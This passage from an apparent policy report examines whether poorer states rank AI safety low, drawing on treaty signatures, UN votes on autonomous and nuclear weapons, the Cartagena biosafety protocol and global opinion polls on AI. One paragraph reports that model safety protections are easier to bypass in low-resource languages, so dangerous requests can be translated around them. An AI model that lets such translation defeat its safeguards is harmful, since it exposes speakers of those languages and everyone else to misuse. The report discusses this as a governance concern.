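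### Present harms as a safety issue

Other critics deny that poorer states rank safety low. They argue that these states worry about different dangers, and that richer states have defined "safety" to exclude those dangers. At an event hosted by Brookings (2025), a speaker on Pacific island nations contrasted controlling future systems with "controlling present damage", such as data centers' use of electricity and water.

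Orembo, a Kenyan policy researcher, distinguishes model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on where and how people use it. Model risks include deception and help with biological weapons. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, or a welfare program that allows no appeal against automated decisions. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still do serious harm in a country without working courts or a data protection authority. Orembo cites an example from the UN's scientific panel, in which translation systems turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

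She accepts that the risks of frontier models are legitimate concerns and objects only to an agenda limited to them. By this wider definition of safety, the G77 talked about the subject far more than its use of the word suggests, because its demands on bias, accountability, jobs and the environment would all be included. But this does not show whether poorer states would support limits on frontier AI. A government can be strict about credit scoring and indifferent to loss of control over AI, and a treaty on either would not address the other.

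The two agendas need some of the same people and institutions. Urvashi Aneja, who founded an Indian research studio, called the lack of capacity to oversee AI one of the least-discussed divides when she spoke in Geneva, according to eTrade for all. A regulator that can test an imported medical system could also learn to investigate a dangerous model. Orembo suggests a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own. Kenya already belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

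Language connects the two agendas most directly. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes a brief by the scientific panel, which reports that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. This leaves speakers of those languages less protected, which is the kind of unequal treatment that Orembo describes. It also makes everyone less safe, because a person anywhere can translate a dangerous request into one of those languages. Tests developed with native speakers allow countries to check how a system performs in their own languages, but many of those speakers live in countries without a safety institute.

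## How poorer states vote, sign and take part

Governments are usually more careful about what they sign or vote for than about what they say in speeches, because other states can hold them to it later. Votes and signatures are also recorded for nearly every country, while quoting speeches means choosing a few. The World Bank's 2025 classification puts 64 of the UN's 193 members in the high-income group, 25 in the low-income group, and all but two of the rest in the middle-income groups. Comparing these groups gives a rough test of whether poorer states are less willing to accept limits.

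### Who signed the call for control of frontier AI

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt open safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and checks by independent evaluators.
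2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Signing commits a government to very little. The leaders did not define thresholds or create an agency (Hindustan Times, 2026), and they promised no money. They did address the main complaint of poorer states by saying that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

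Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at launch.

| Income group | Countries that signed at launch |
|---|---|
| High (15) | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates |
| Upper-middle (4) | Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye |
| Lower-middle (1) | Kenya |
| Low (0) | None |

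Nearly a quarter of high-income UN members signed the Call, compared with about 4% of the others. The list depends partly on whom the organizers knew, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that poorer states care less about the dangers of frontier AI. Støre says that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek article based on interviews by the Wall Street Journal. Leaders outside that circle may have heard of the Call only when it appeared. Other countries could still join, and the total had reached 21 by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

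The Jakarta Post reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at launch. Four of the six are rich. The American and Chinese absences matter most because those countries' companies build nearly all frontier models. The United States clearly chose not to sign, as President Donald Trump told the General Assembly the day after the launch that his country would reject any globalist plan to control AI. Reporter.gr observes that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly consume AI rather than develop it.

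Poorer states made up a larger share of the signatories to an earlier, equally non-binding statement from the 2024 Seoul summit. In it, 27 countries agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for instance by helping armed groups make chemical or biological weapons. The signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* include nine poorer states: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first such summit in 2023, recognizing risks from both misuse and loss of control, according to a UK government press release. The hosts of both summits decided whom to invite, and they invited some large poorer states.

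The United States also signed in Seoul. Nine months later, it and Britain declined to sign a declaration in Paris that called for transparent AI and international rules, while China and around 60 other countries signed, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). The United States had changed presidents in those months, but its wealth had not changed much. India signed in Seoul but was missing from the Call, and its income group did not change either.

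Some governments' signatures match their speeches at the UN. Türkiye, which wanted a UN convention on AI, signed the Call, and so did South Africa. Nigeria's record is harder to interpret, because it signed the Seoul statement but two years later its vice president spoke against alarm about AI. Pakistan was willing to consider pacing but was not among the launch signatories.

### How states vote on autonomous weapons

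Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person intervening. The General Assembly and its disarmament committee have voted on them several times. The figures come from two United Nations releases, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

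| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2025 | Completion of draft elements, with a view to future negotiations | 164 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support hardly changed as the resolutions became more demanding. At least 102 of the 163 votes for the 2026 resolution came from countries that are not high-income, about four fifths of the UN's poorer members. This minimum assumes that every high-income state except the three opponents voted in favor.

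In 2025, six states voted against and seven abstained. Eight of these thirteen were poorer states, about 6% of that group, and five were rich ones, about 8% of the high-income group. Income therefore hardly predicts how a state votes on this subject.

The poor states that voted against are unusual. Mali, Niger and Burundi don't have large industries making autonomous weapons, so commercial interest is an unlikely motive. Mali's military rulers relied on Russian fighters in 2023, and Niger's new junta was moving closer to Moscow, so they may have voted with an ally. India, by contrast, has a large army and a growing defense industry. It neither voted against nor abstained in 2025.

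In the same 2025 session, the Assembly voted on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It demanded, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, that people keep control of these systems. Six of the nine opponents (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) have nuclear weapons. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The 118 supporters must have included at least 58 countries outside the high-income group, and probably many more.

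### Who stopped the autonomous weapons talks

Assembly votes cannot create a treaty, so the more important meeting was in Geneva. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties, met there from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of them could block negotiations.

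Support for negotiations grew quickly before the November meeting. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, more than half of its members. By the end of the meeting, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

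Poorer states helped to lead this effort. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

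Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", and nobody seemed sure what that meant. Overnight, the majority made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an "instrument" that might contain binding and non-binding parts. At around two in the morning, a new draft would have had states negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". Both were gone by half past three. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

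Accounts differ over how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible, and Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, also attributes the strongest resistance to them. But according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Guardian report, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. Most likely, the United States weakened the proposal earlier and Russia alone held out in the final hours. In September, both had insisted on cutting parts of the experts' report that the talks would build on, including all references to how states design and develop these weapons.

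Other rich states may have been relieved. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the makers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement, though it also describes European and NATO states as open to a new protocol. It says China and Iran expressed support or openness. None of the accounts names a low-income country as an obstacle.

However, about a third of the UN's members, most of them poorer states, have never joined the convention, which put them at another disadvantage. Egypt is one of them, and on the last day its delegation shouted at the chair because the conference had shut non-members out of the negotiations. More African and Asian members would have strengthened the majority, but they could not have overcome one Russian objection.

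Russia's conduct also shows that arguments about the proper forum may be tactical. In 2023 it voted against the Assembly's resolution partly because, it said, the text undermined the convention's group of experts, but in 2026 it blocked a treaty mandate in the convention itself. States that want a treaty can still negotiate one elsewhere, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008, but a treaty without the main producers would leave most of the danger.

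### Nuclear bans

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to make, own, host or threaten to use nuclear weapons. States adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to one, and it entered into force in 2021. By late 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had become parties. Of the parties, 26 are in Latin America and the Caribbean, 18 in Africa, 14 in Asia, 11 in the Pacific and 5 in Europe.

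| Income group, 2025 | UN members | Parties to the ban | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| Middle | 102 | 48 | 47% |
| Low | 25 | 5 | 20% |

The other five parties are Venezuela, which the World Bank does not classify, and four that are not UN members, such as the Holy See. Middle-income states are the most likely to have joined. Low-income states are about as unlikely to have joined as rich ones, but for different reasons. Many rich states rely on American nuclear weapons for their defense. Several low-income states, including Madagascar, Mozambique and Togo, do not oppose the treaty and have signed it, but have not yet ratified it.

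All nine nuclear-armed countries have refused to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Four of them (China, India, North Korea and Pakistan) are poorer states, so having nuclear weapons predicts refusal much better than wealth does.

Many of the same countries had already joined nuclear-weapon-free zones, in which neighboring states agree not to build, acquire or station nuclear weapons on their territory.

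| Region and treaty | Opened for signature | Parties | High-income parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean (Tlatelolco) | 1967 | 33 | 10 |
| South Pacific (Rarotonga) | 1985 | 13 | 3 |
| Southeast Asia (Bangkok) | 1995 | 10 | 2 |
| Africa (Pelindaba) | 1996 | More than 40 | 1 |
| Central Asia (Semipalatinsk) | 2006 | 5 | 0 |

More than 100 states belong to these zones, and fewer than one in six of them is rich. Europe and North America have no such zone, except that Mexico belongs to the Latin American one. In 2025, the Assembly voted 173 to 3 in favour of a zone in the Middle East, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against, but the region's states have not managed to create it.

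Joining these zones often required no sacrifice. Fiji, for example, gave up nothing because it could never have built a nuclear bomb. A few members did make a real sacrifice. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the African zone. Kazakhstan sent more than a thousand Soviet warheads back to Russia. Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear programs that worried their neighbors, and each accepted the Latin American treaty in full only in 1994.

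Every nuclear-weapon-free zone lets its members use nuclear power for peaceful purposes. Poorer states in these zones therefore gave up nuclear weapons but kept their right to the part of the technology that could help them develop.

### Engineered organisms

The demand for strict rules in the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety came from poorer states. The protocol, adopted in 2000, covers trade in living modified organisms, which are plants, animals and microbes genetically altered with modern biotechnology. In practice it deals mostly with seeds and crops. An exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of modified seeds, and the country normally has 270 days to accept or refuse. It can refuse as a precaution, without proof that the seeds would do harm.

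African governments negotiated as a group, with the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher as their chief spokesman. He also spoke for most of the G77 and China. They wanted to require importers' consent for bulk shipments of grain as well as seeds, a right to consider the effects on small farmers, and rules that would make somebody pay for any damage.

Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, which all exported crops, resisted these demands. The two sides fought over grain until the talks collapsed in Cartagena in February 1999, but they reached a deal in Montreal eleven months later. Under the deal, seeds for planting need advance consent, while grain for food or animal feed faces lighter rules based on sharing information. Importing countries may take some social and economic effects into account. Governments put off deciding who pays for damage,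 and partly settled this in a separate agreement in 2010.

The protocol now has 173 parties, including nearly all low-income states. Of the six exporters that resisted it, only Uruguay has joined. The United States has never ratified the parent treaty on biodiversity, so it cannot join the protocol.

These poorer states clearly did not regard strict rules as a luxury. But safety was only one of their motives, and many governments wanted to protect local farmers from foreign seed companies. The protocol also gives the importing country the power to refuse, while a limit on frontier AI could give that power to the countries that already lead. Modified maize is a much smaller danger than an engineered virus, so the case is weak evidence of how these states would respond to a proposal to restrict pathogen research.

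African governments had fought for strict rules on imported seeds, but they took a very different view when they expected to benefit from an engineered organism. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 2018, campaigners asked the parties to the biodiversity treaty for a moratorium on releasing organisms with gene drives. African negotiators opposed it because they did not want a ban to block a possible weapon against malaria. The parties settled on caution and case-by-case risk assessment instead.

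### Do states resist limits on what they want?

These cases suggest that poorer states support limits on technologies they don't expect to profit from, and resist limits on those they want. Most could not build nuclear or autonomous weapons soon, and they support bans on both. They expected foreign companies to gain most from modified seeds, and they demanded strict controls. But they wanted nuclear power and malaria-free mosquitoes, and they avoided commitments that would rule these out.

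Türkiye follows the pattern closely. It makes and exports military drones, and it abstained in the 2023 and 2025 votes on autonomous weapons. But it signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which covers a technology in which it has no leading laboratory.

Rich states follow the same pattern, though. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand have neither nuclear weapons nor frontier laboratories, and all three have joined the nuclear ban and proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States leads in frontier AI and has opposed binding rules on both frontier AI and autonomous weapons. In the Cartagena negotiations, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay sided with the rich exporters because they sold the same crops, even though they were not rich by the World Bank's definition. A country's position seems to depend more on what it produces than on how much its people earn.

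Several cases don't fit this pattern. Brazil ratified the Cartagena Protocol in 2003 and later became the world's second-largest grower of genetically modified crops. The United Arab Emirates has spent heavily on developing its own AI models, but it signed the Call. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army that uses armed drones, but it was one of the first countries to ask for a ban on autonomous weapons. It may have calculated that a ban would restrain India more than itself. Burkina Faso hosted field research for gene-drive mosquitoes, but its military government stopped the project in August 2025. Argentina has abstained on autonomous weapons since Javier Milei took office, probably more because of his politics than because of the country's exports.

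Explaining votes by what each government expects to gain from a technology risks circular reasoning. Nobody has measured these expectations, so a researcher may infer them from the same votes they are meant to explain. A better test would be a limit that poorer states have not yet voted on, such as a ban on publishing the parameters of the most capable models. If expected gains do shape votes, many states that support mandatory safety tests would oppose such a ban, because they rely on free models.

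### Who can afford to take part

The most common evidence that poorer states neglect AI governance is that they don't take part in it. The count of 118 absent countries that Costa Rica's minister gave in Geneva comes from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. In 2024, the body looked at seven major initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. It found that 118 countries had joined none of them and that seven countries, all rich, had joined them all.

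The number is a poor measure of interest, because most countries could not have joined. Only G7 members can join a G7 statement, only G20 members can adopt the G20's principles as a group, and the summit hosts chose their guests. The number does show how few countries get to write the early rules.

Many more states take part when participation is open to all and requires little work. In 2025, 177 of the UN's 193 members voted on the autonomous weapons resolution, and 156 delegations made general statements to the disarmament committee that autumn. Only 128 states belong to the conventional weapons treaty, which a government has to ratify and then follow through meetings in Geneva. We would expect this pattern if governments were short of staff. Some states miss votes for another reason, since a member that falls two years behind on its UN dues can lose its vote.

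During the 2025 session, delegations asked for 160 separate votes on disarmament proposals or parts of them, too many for a mission with three diplomats to study each one. Some small states have no mission in Geneva, and others share an office there that the Commonwealth runs. Article 36, a British disarmament group, found in 2016 that the lower a country's income, the less likely it was to attend disarmament meetings, speak at them or hold office.

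Poorer states can partly make up for small delegations by pooling their negotiators. In the biosafety talks, one Ethiopian scientist could speak for dozens of governments because they had agreed on what they wanted. This works less well on frontier AI, where Argentina, India and Kenya want different things.

A small amount of money would also help. If a return flight costs $2,000 and a day in Geneva costs $400, sending one diplomat to all three sessions that the seven states proposed for 2027 would cost about $20,000, including weekends. Sending two diplomats from each of 65 poorer states would cost $2.6 million, less than a thousandth of what Guterres wants for the Global Fund for AI. The conventional weapons treaty already has a sponsorship program that pays for some delegates, but it depends on donations.

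A shortage of staff should reduce a country's participation in every subject, while low priority should reduce it only in some. Nearly all low-income states have joined the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety, but only a fifth have joined the nuclear ban treaty, a difference that staff shortages alone cannot explain. However, the protocol has been open for seventeen years longer, and an international environmental fund helped more than 120 countries draft their biosafety laws. Governments also had a reason to care about imported seeds. States received less help to join the nuclear ban and faced some pressure to stay out, since in 2020 the United States urged parties to withdraw.

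Small staffs are an unconvincing explanation for delays in larger countries. Brazil has one of the most experienced diplomatic services in the world and was the first country to sign the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, but it had still not ratified it eight years later, which must reflect a political choice. Togo signed on the same day and had not ratified it either, but its delay could as easily reflect a shortage of lawyers.

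## What surveys find about technological risk in richer and poorer countries

Governments' speeches and votes may not reflect what their people want. A government that gives AI safety a low priority could be following a public with more pressing worries, as the claim assumes, or ignoring a public that is worried about AI. Pollsters now ask people in dozens of countries the same questions about AI, so we can compare public opinion in richer and poorer countries. However, most of the questions are about AI in general, and hardly any mention catastrophe.

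### How worried people are

Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed about 50,000 people between February and June 2026. Its report *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones. The table gives the median country's figure for each group.

| Share of adults who | High-income | Middle-income |
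|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Are not sure how it will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% |
| Are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |

People in poorer countries were less worried than people in richer ones, but no more excited. They were also less likely to expect job losses, only partly because more of them were unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, roughly 55% in poorer countries expected losses, compared with 71% in richer ones. The question about rich and poor covered only each respondent's own country, so it did not measure the G77's worry that AI will widen the gap between countries.

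A country's wealth may matter less to its people's views of AI than whether it is Western. Cave, in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, describes a 2026 survey by Gallup and Microsoft of at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Positive emotions about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of them. According to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*, an Italian article on the same survey, the seven rich Western countries were all among the eight most worried, from the United States (74% of those who knew of AI) to Malta (57%). But in Singapore and Israel, which are also rich, more than two thirds of people expected AI mostly to improve daily life, as in Nigeria. Among poorer countries, negative emotions outweighed positive ones in Egypt and Palestine, and Bangladeshis were even less likely than Americans to think AI would help their country.

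Pew's comparison includes no low-income countries. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, does include them, and in 2021 it found nearly the opposite pattern. Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said help and 28% said harm, according to the foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*. In Eastern Africa, 51% expected mostly harm, compared with 13% in Eastern Asia, according to its *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*.

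The two polls covered different sets of countries and used different questions. The older one predates ChatGPT, so many of its respondents were judging something they had never used. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Methodology* (2026) does not list AI among the main research priorities for the 2025 poll. The best evidence on the poorest countries is therefore old, and it does not support the idea that poor people are too busy to worry about AI.

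Surveys that ask about benefits find more hope in poorer countries. The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries with 63% of the world's population, in 36 languages. Overall, 64% expected AI to improve productivity, compared with 70% in countries that score low or medium on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy (Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*). Only 13% expected AI to eliminate jobs, far fewer than in Pew's survey. The UN seems to have asked people about their own work, while Pew asked about jobs in the whole country, and many people may expect AI to replace other workers but not themselves.

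The Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey by a French polling company, measures whether products and services that use AI make people excited or nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found the world almost evenly split, with people in Asia and Latin America more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reported that in the previous year's survey, excitement was highest in countries where people expected AI to help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. Votes at the UN suggest that governments are similarly more willing to limit technologies they don't expect to profit from.

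### Poorer people within each country

Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in a number of countries, people with lower household incomes and less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. They had also heard less about it. This pattern in general concern is the opposite of what we would expect if daily hardship left poor people no room to worry about AI.

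Jobs are an exception. In many middle-income countries, people with higher incomes were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer people were more often unsure. Familiarity with AI may explain both results better than hardship does, since people who know more about AI tend to be more optimistic about it in general but more pessimistic about jobs.

Awareness of AI differs widely between countries. In Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026), 53% of Singaporeans had heard a lot about AI, compared with 4% of Bangladeshis. But the share in Nigeria rose by 14 percentage points in a year, so attitudes there could be quite different by the next survey.

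### What people call their country's biggest problems

Afrobarometer, an African research network, asks people in face-to-face interviews to name up to three problems their government should address. In the 2021–2023 round, which covered 39 countries, people named unemployment most often, and other common answers included the economy, health care, roads and water. In Latin America, the yearly Latinobarómetro survey usually finds that crime and economic troubles are the top concerns. Dangerous technology is not among the leading answers in either region.

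These results support the first part of the claim, that poorer states have more urgent uses for their money and attention. But Americans also tend to name the economy, immigration or their own government when Gallup asks a similar question. People rarely think first of a danger that has not happened yet, even in a country that could easily afford to address it. A low rank doesn't show indifference either, since someone who names unemployment may also fear an engineered virus.

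People are much more likely to pick AI as a concern when pollsters include it in a list. Public First, a British firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or geopolitical rivalry.

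People can also worry about many things at once, but a government's staff and budget are limited. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) shows that at least half of the world's people worried about each of the everyday hazards in the 2025 World Risk Poll. Traffic accidents ranked first and severe weather second.

### Inglehart's theory and the environmental surveys

The best-known theory behind the claim's first link comes from the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart. In the 1970s, he argued that people most value whatever is scarce. People who lack food or physical safety focus on getting them, while people who take them for granted care more about less immediate concerns, such as free expression and the environment. He also thought that people form most of their values when young, so a country's values should change slowly after it becomes rich, as people who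 grew up secure replace their elders.

Inglehart measured these values by asking people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He classed people who chose the first two goals as materialists and people who chose the last two as postmaterialists. As he predicted, postmaterialists are more common in rich countries and in generations that grew up in comfort.

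If the theory also applies to dangerous technology, rising incomes would take decades to make people in poorer countries care about it. In the economic models of risk and growth, by contrast, people become more cautious as soon as they get richer.

The theory did badly when researchers tested it on environmental concern. In 1992, Gallup asked people in 24 rich and poor countries about the environment. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Angela Mertig found that people in the poorer countries were at least as concerned on most measures, and often more so. Steven Brechin and Willett Kempton reached a similar conclusion in 1994.

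Inglehart replied in 1995 that people in poor countries worry about the environment because their air and water are dirty, while people in rich countries worry because their values have changed. He may well be right, but he still accepts that poverty does not stop people from caring about a danger they can see, which is the point that matters most for the claim.

His defenders had better evidence on willingness to pay. The sociologist Axel Franzen found in 2003 that people in richer countries were more willing to accept higher prices or taxes to protect the environment. But a poor family may refuse because it can't afford to pay more, however much it cares. Peter Andre and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2024 by asking about a share of income. Of about 130,000 people surveyed in 125 countries, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming.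 The proportion who said yes tended to be higher in poorer countries, though respondents in every country could say yes without having to pay.

Newer results also fit the theory poorly. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high* reports that a record 75% of the world's people considered climate change a serious threat to their country in 2025, while concern became less intense in high-income countries. People also underestimated how concerned their fellow citizens were. If politicians make the same mistake, a government may give a danger low priority because it doesn't realize how worried voters are.

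It is less certain that any of this applies to frontier AI. Farmers can see a drought, and many Africans remember Ebola, but nobody has lived through a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Inglehart's idea may still hold for dangers that people know only from experts' warnings. It would then predict that people in poor countries are strongly concerned about pathogens but only weakly concerned about superintelligence, but surveys have not compared the two.

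### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The second step in the argument is that poorer states distrust safety rules from richer ones. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how much people in 25 countries trusted their own country, the United States, the EU and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the median share with at least some trust, calculated from the paper's country results.

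| Trusted to regulate AI | 16 high-income countries | 9 middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 54% |
| United States | 35% (without Americans) | 50% |
| European Union | 54% | 42% |
| China | 22% | 39% |

People in the poorer countries had more trust in the United States to regulate AI than people in other rich countries did. Trust ranged from 23% in Türkiye to 79% in Nigeria. More Nigerians trusted the United States or China to regulate AI than trusted their own country (46%). The suspicion that G77 diplomats voice in Geneva may therefore be stronger among officials than among the public, or it may vary by country. People can also believe that the United States would regulate AI effectively but for its own benefit.

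Pew Research Center asked the same questions in 12 other countries, most of them middle-income. *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. Because the countries were different, these figures don't show that trust in the United States has fallen. They suggest that an agreement with China's support would be easier to defend in Pakistan or Malaysia than one that only Western governments had drafted.

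People can support regulation without trusting the regulator. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70% thought AI needed regulation. Probably few of them had a treaty on frontier models in mind.

### Whether governments match their publics

The next table sets the 2025 results from Poushter and colleagues beside what eight governments said or did in September 2026.

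| Country | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | Rejected global control of AI |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | Did not sign the Call at launch |
| Argentina | 39% | 13% | Opposed regulating AI in advance |
| Kenya | 31% | 17% | Signed the Call for Control |
| South Africa | 30% | 18% | Signed the Call for Control |
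| Türkiye | 26% | 19% | Signed the Call for Control |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | Spoke against alarm |
| India | 19% | 16% | Claimed a right to its own models |

The American and Argentine governments were the most hostile to rules, but their people were among the most worried. The three governments that signed the Call had fairly relaxed publics. Only India and Nigeria seem to roughly fit the claim. Their governments and publics both seem relatively unworried, although slightly more Nigerians were concerned than excited.

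These cases give little reason to think that public opinion determines what governments do about frontier AI, though eight countries are too few to establish a pattern, and more than a year passed between the survey and the speeches. Husan Chahal, an AI risk researcher, told Cave that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. She added that they may still be concerned about catastrophic risks, even if their policies emphasize them less.

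### What the answers can and cannot measure

Some of the optimism in poorer countries probably reflects who answers the surveys. Ipsos conducts most of its international surveys online, and it warns that its samples in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated and connected than the general population. In a 21-country survey by Ipsos (2026) for Google, about two thirds of people had used an AI tool. In the Gallup survey, the figure for the median country was only 43%. The two surveys covered different countries, but such a large difference suggests that Ipsos reached far more users.

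The heaviest users of AI are the least worried about it in almost every country Gallup surveyed. Among Americans, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of those who had never tried AI. Whether using AI reduces worry or less worried people use it more, a sample with too many users will make people in a poor country look less worried than they are.

Pew avoids this problem by interviewing people face to face in most of the poorer countries, but many of them give no opinion. In 2025, 26% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians did not answer the question about concern and excitement. Excluding them raises the share who were mainly concerned from 19% to 26% in India and from 24% to 30% in Nigeria. Across all 25 countries, the same adjustment narrows the difference between the medians of the richer and poorer groups only from five percentage points to about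 four.

The answer options in a survey also affect the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people took it (37% in Pew's latest survey), and the share with a positive view fell to 9%. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the wording changed the size of the gap more than its direction.

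It is hard to know what people mean when they say they are worried about AI. Pew asks about "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life", which may make people think of a lost job or a fake voice on the phone more readily than a catastrophe. South Koreans are among the most likely to expect job losses and greater inequality from AI, yet among the least likely to be mainly concerned about it. General concern is evidently a poor guide even to the specific fears that pollsters do ask about, so it probably reveals little about fears of losing control of AI.

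### The missing question about growth and catastrophe

No major cross-national survey seems to have included the most useful question, which is how much risk of catastrophe people would accept in return for faster growth.

Among surveys on AI, the one for Google comes closest to measuring how people weigh technological progress against risk. Respondents preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it might harm. But the only risk in that choice was to existing businesses, and Google has an interest in the result because it sells AI.

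Other surveys ask whether people would give up growth or jobs to reduce environmental harm rather than technological risk. The World Values Survey, which Inglehart founded, has long asked people to choose between protecting the environment, even if it slows growth and some jobs are lost, and putting growth first, even if the environment suffers to some extent. Answers do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Afrobarometer has asked whether governments should act on climate change now even if this is expensive or leads to job losses, and most people who had heard of climate change agreed.

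An older poll, from 2017, asked about both catastrophic risks and international authority, though not about growth. The polling firm ComRes surveyed people in Australia, Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity. About seven in ten wanted a new supranational organization that could make enforceable decisions on global risks, but they did not have to give anything up in return.

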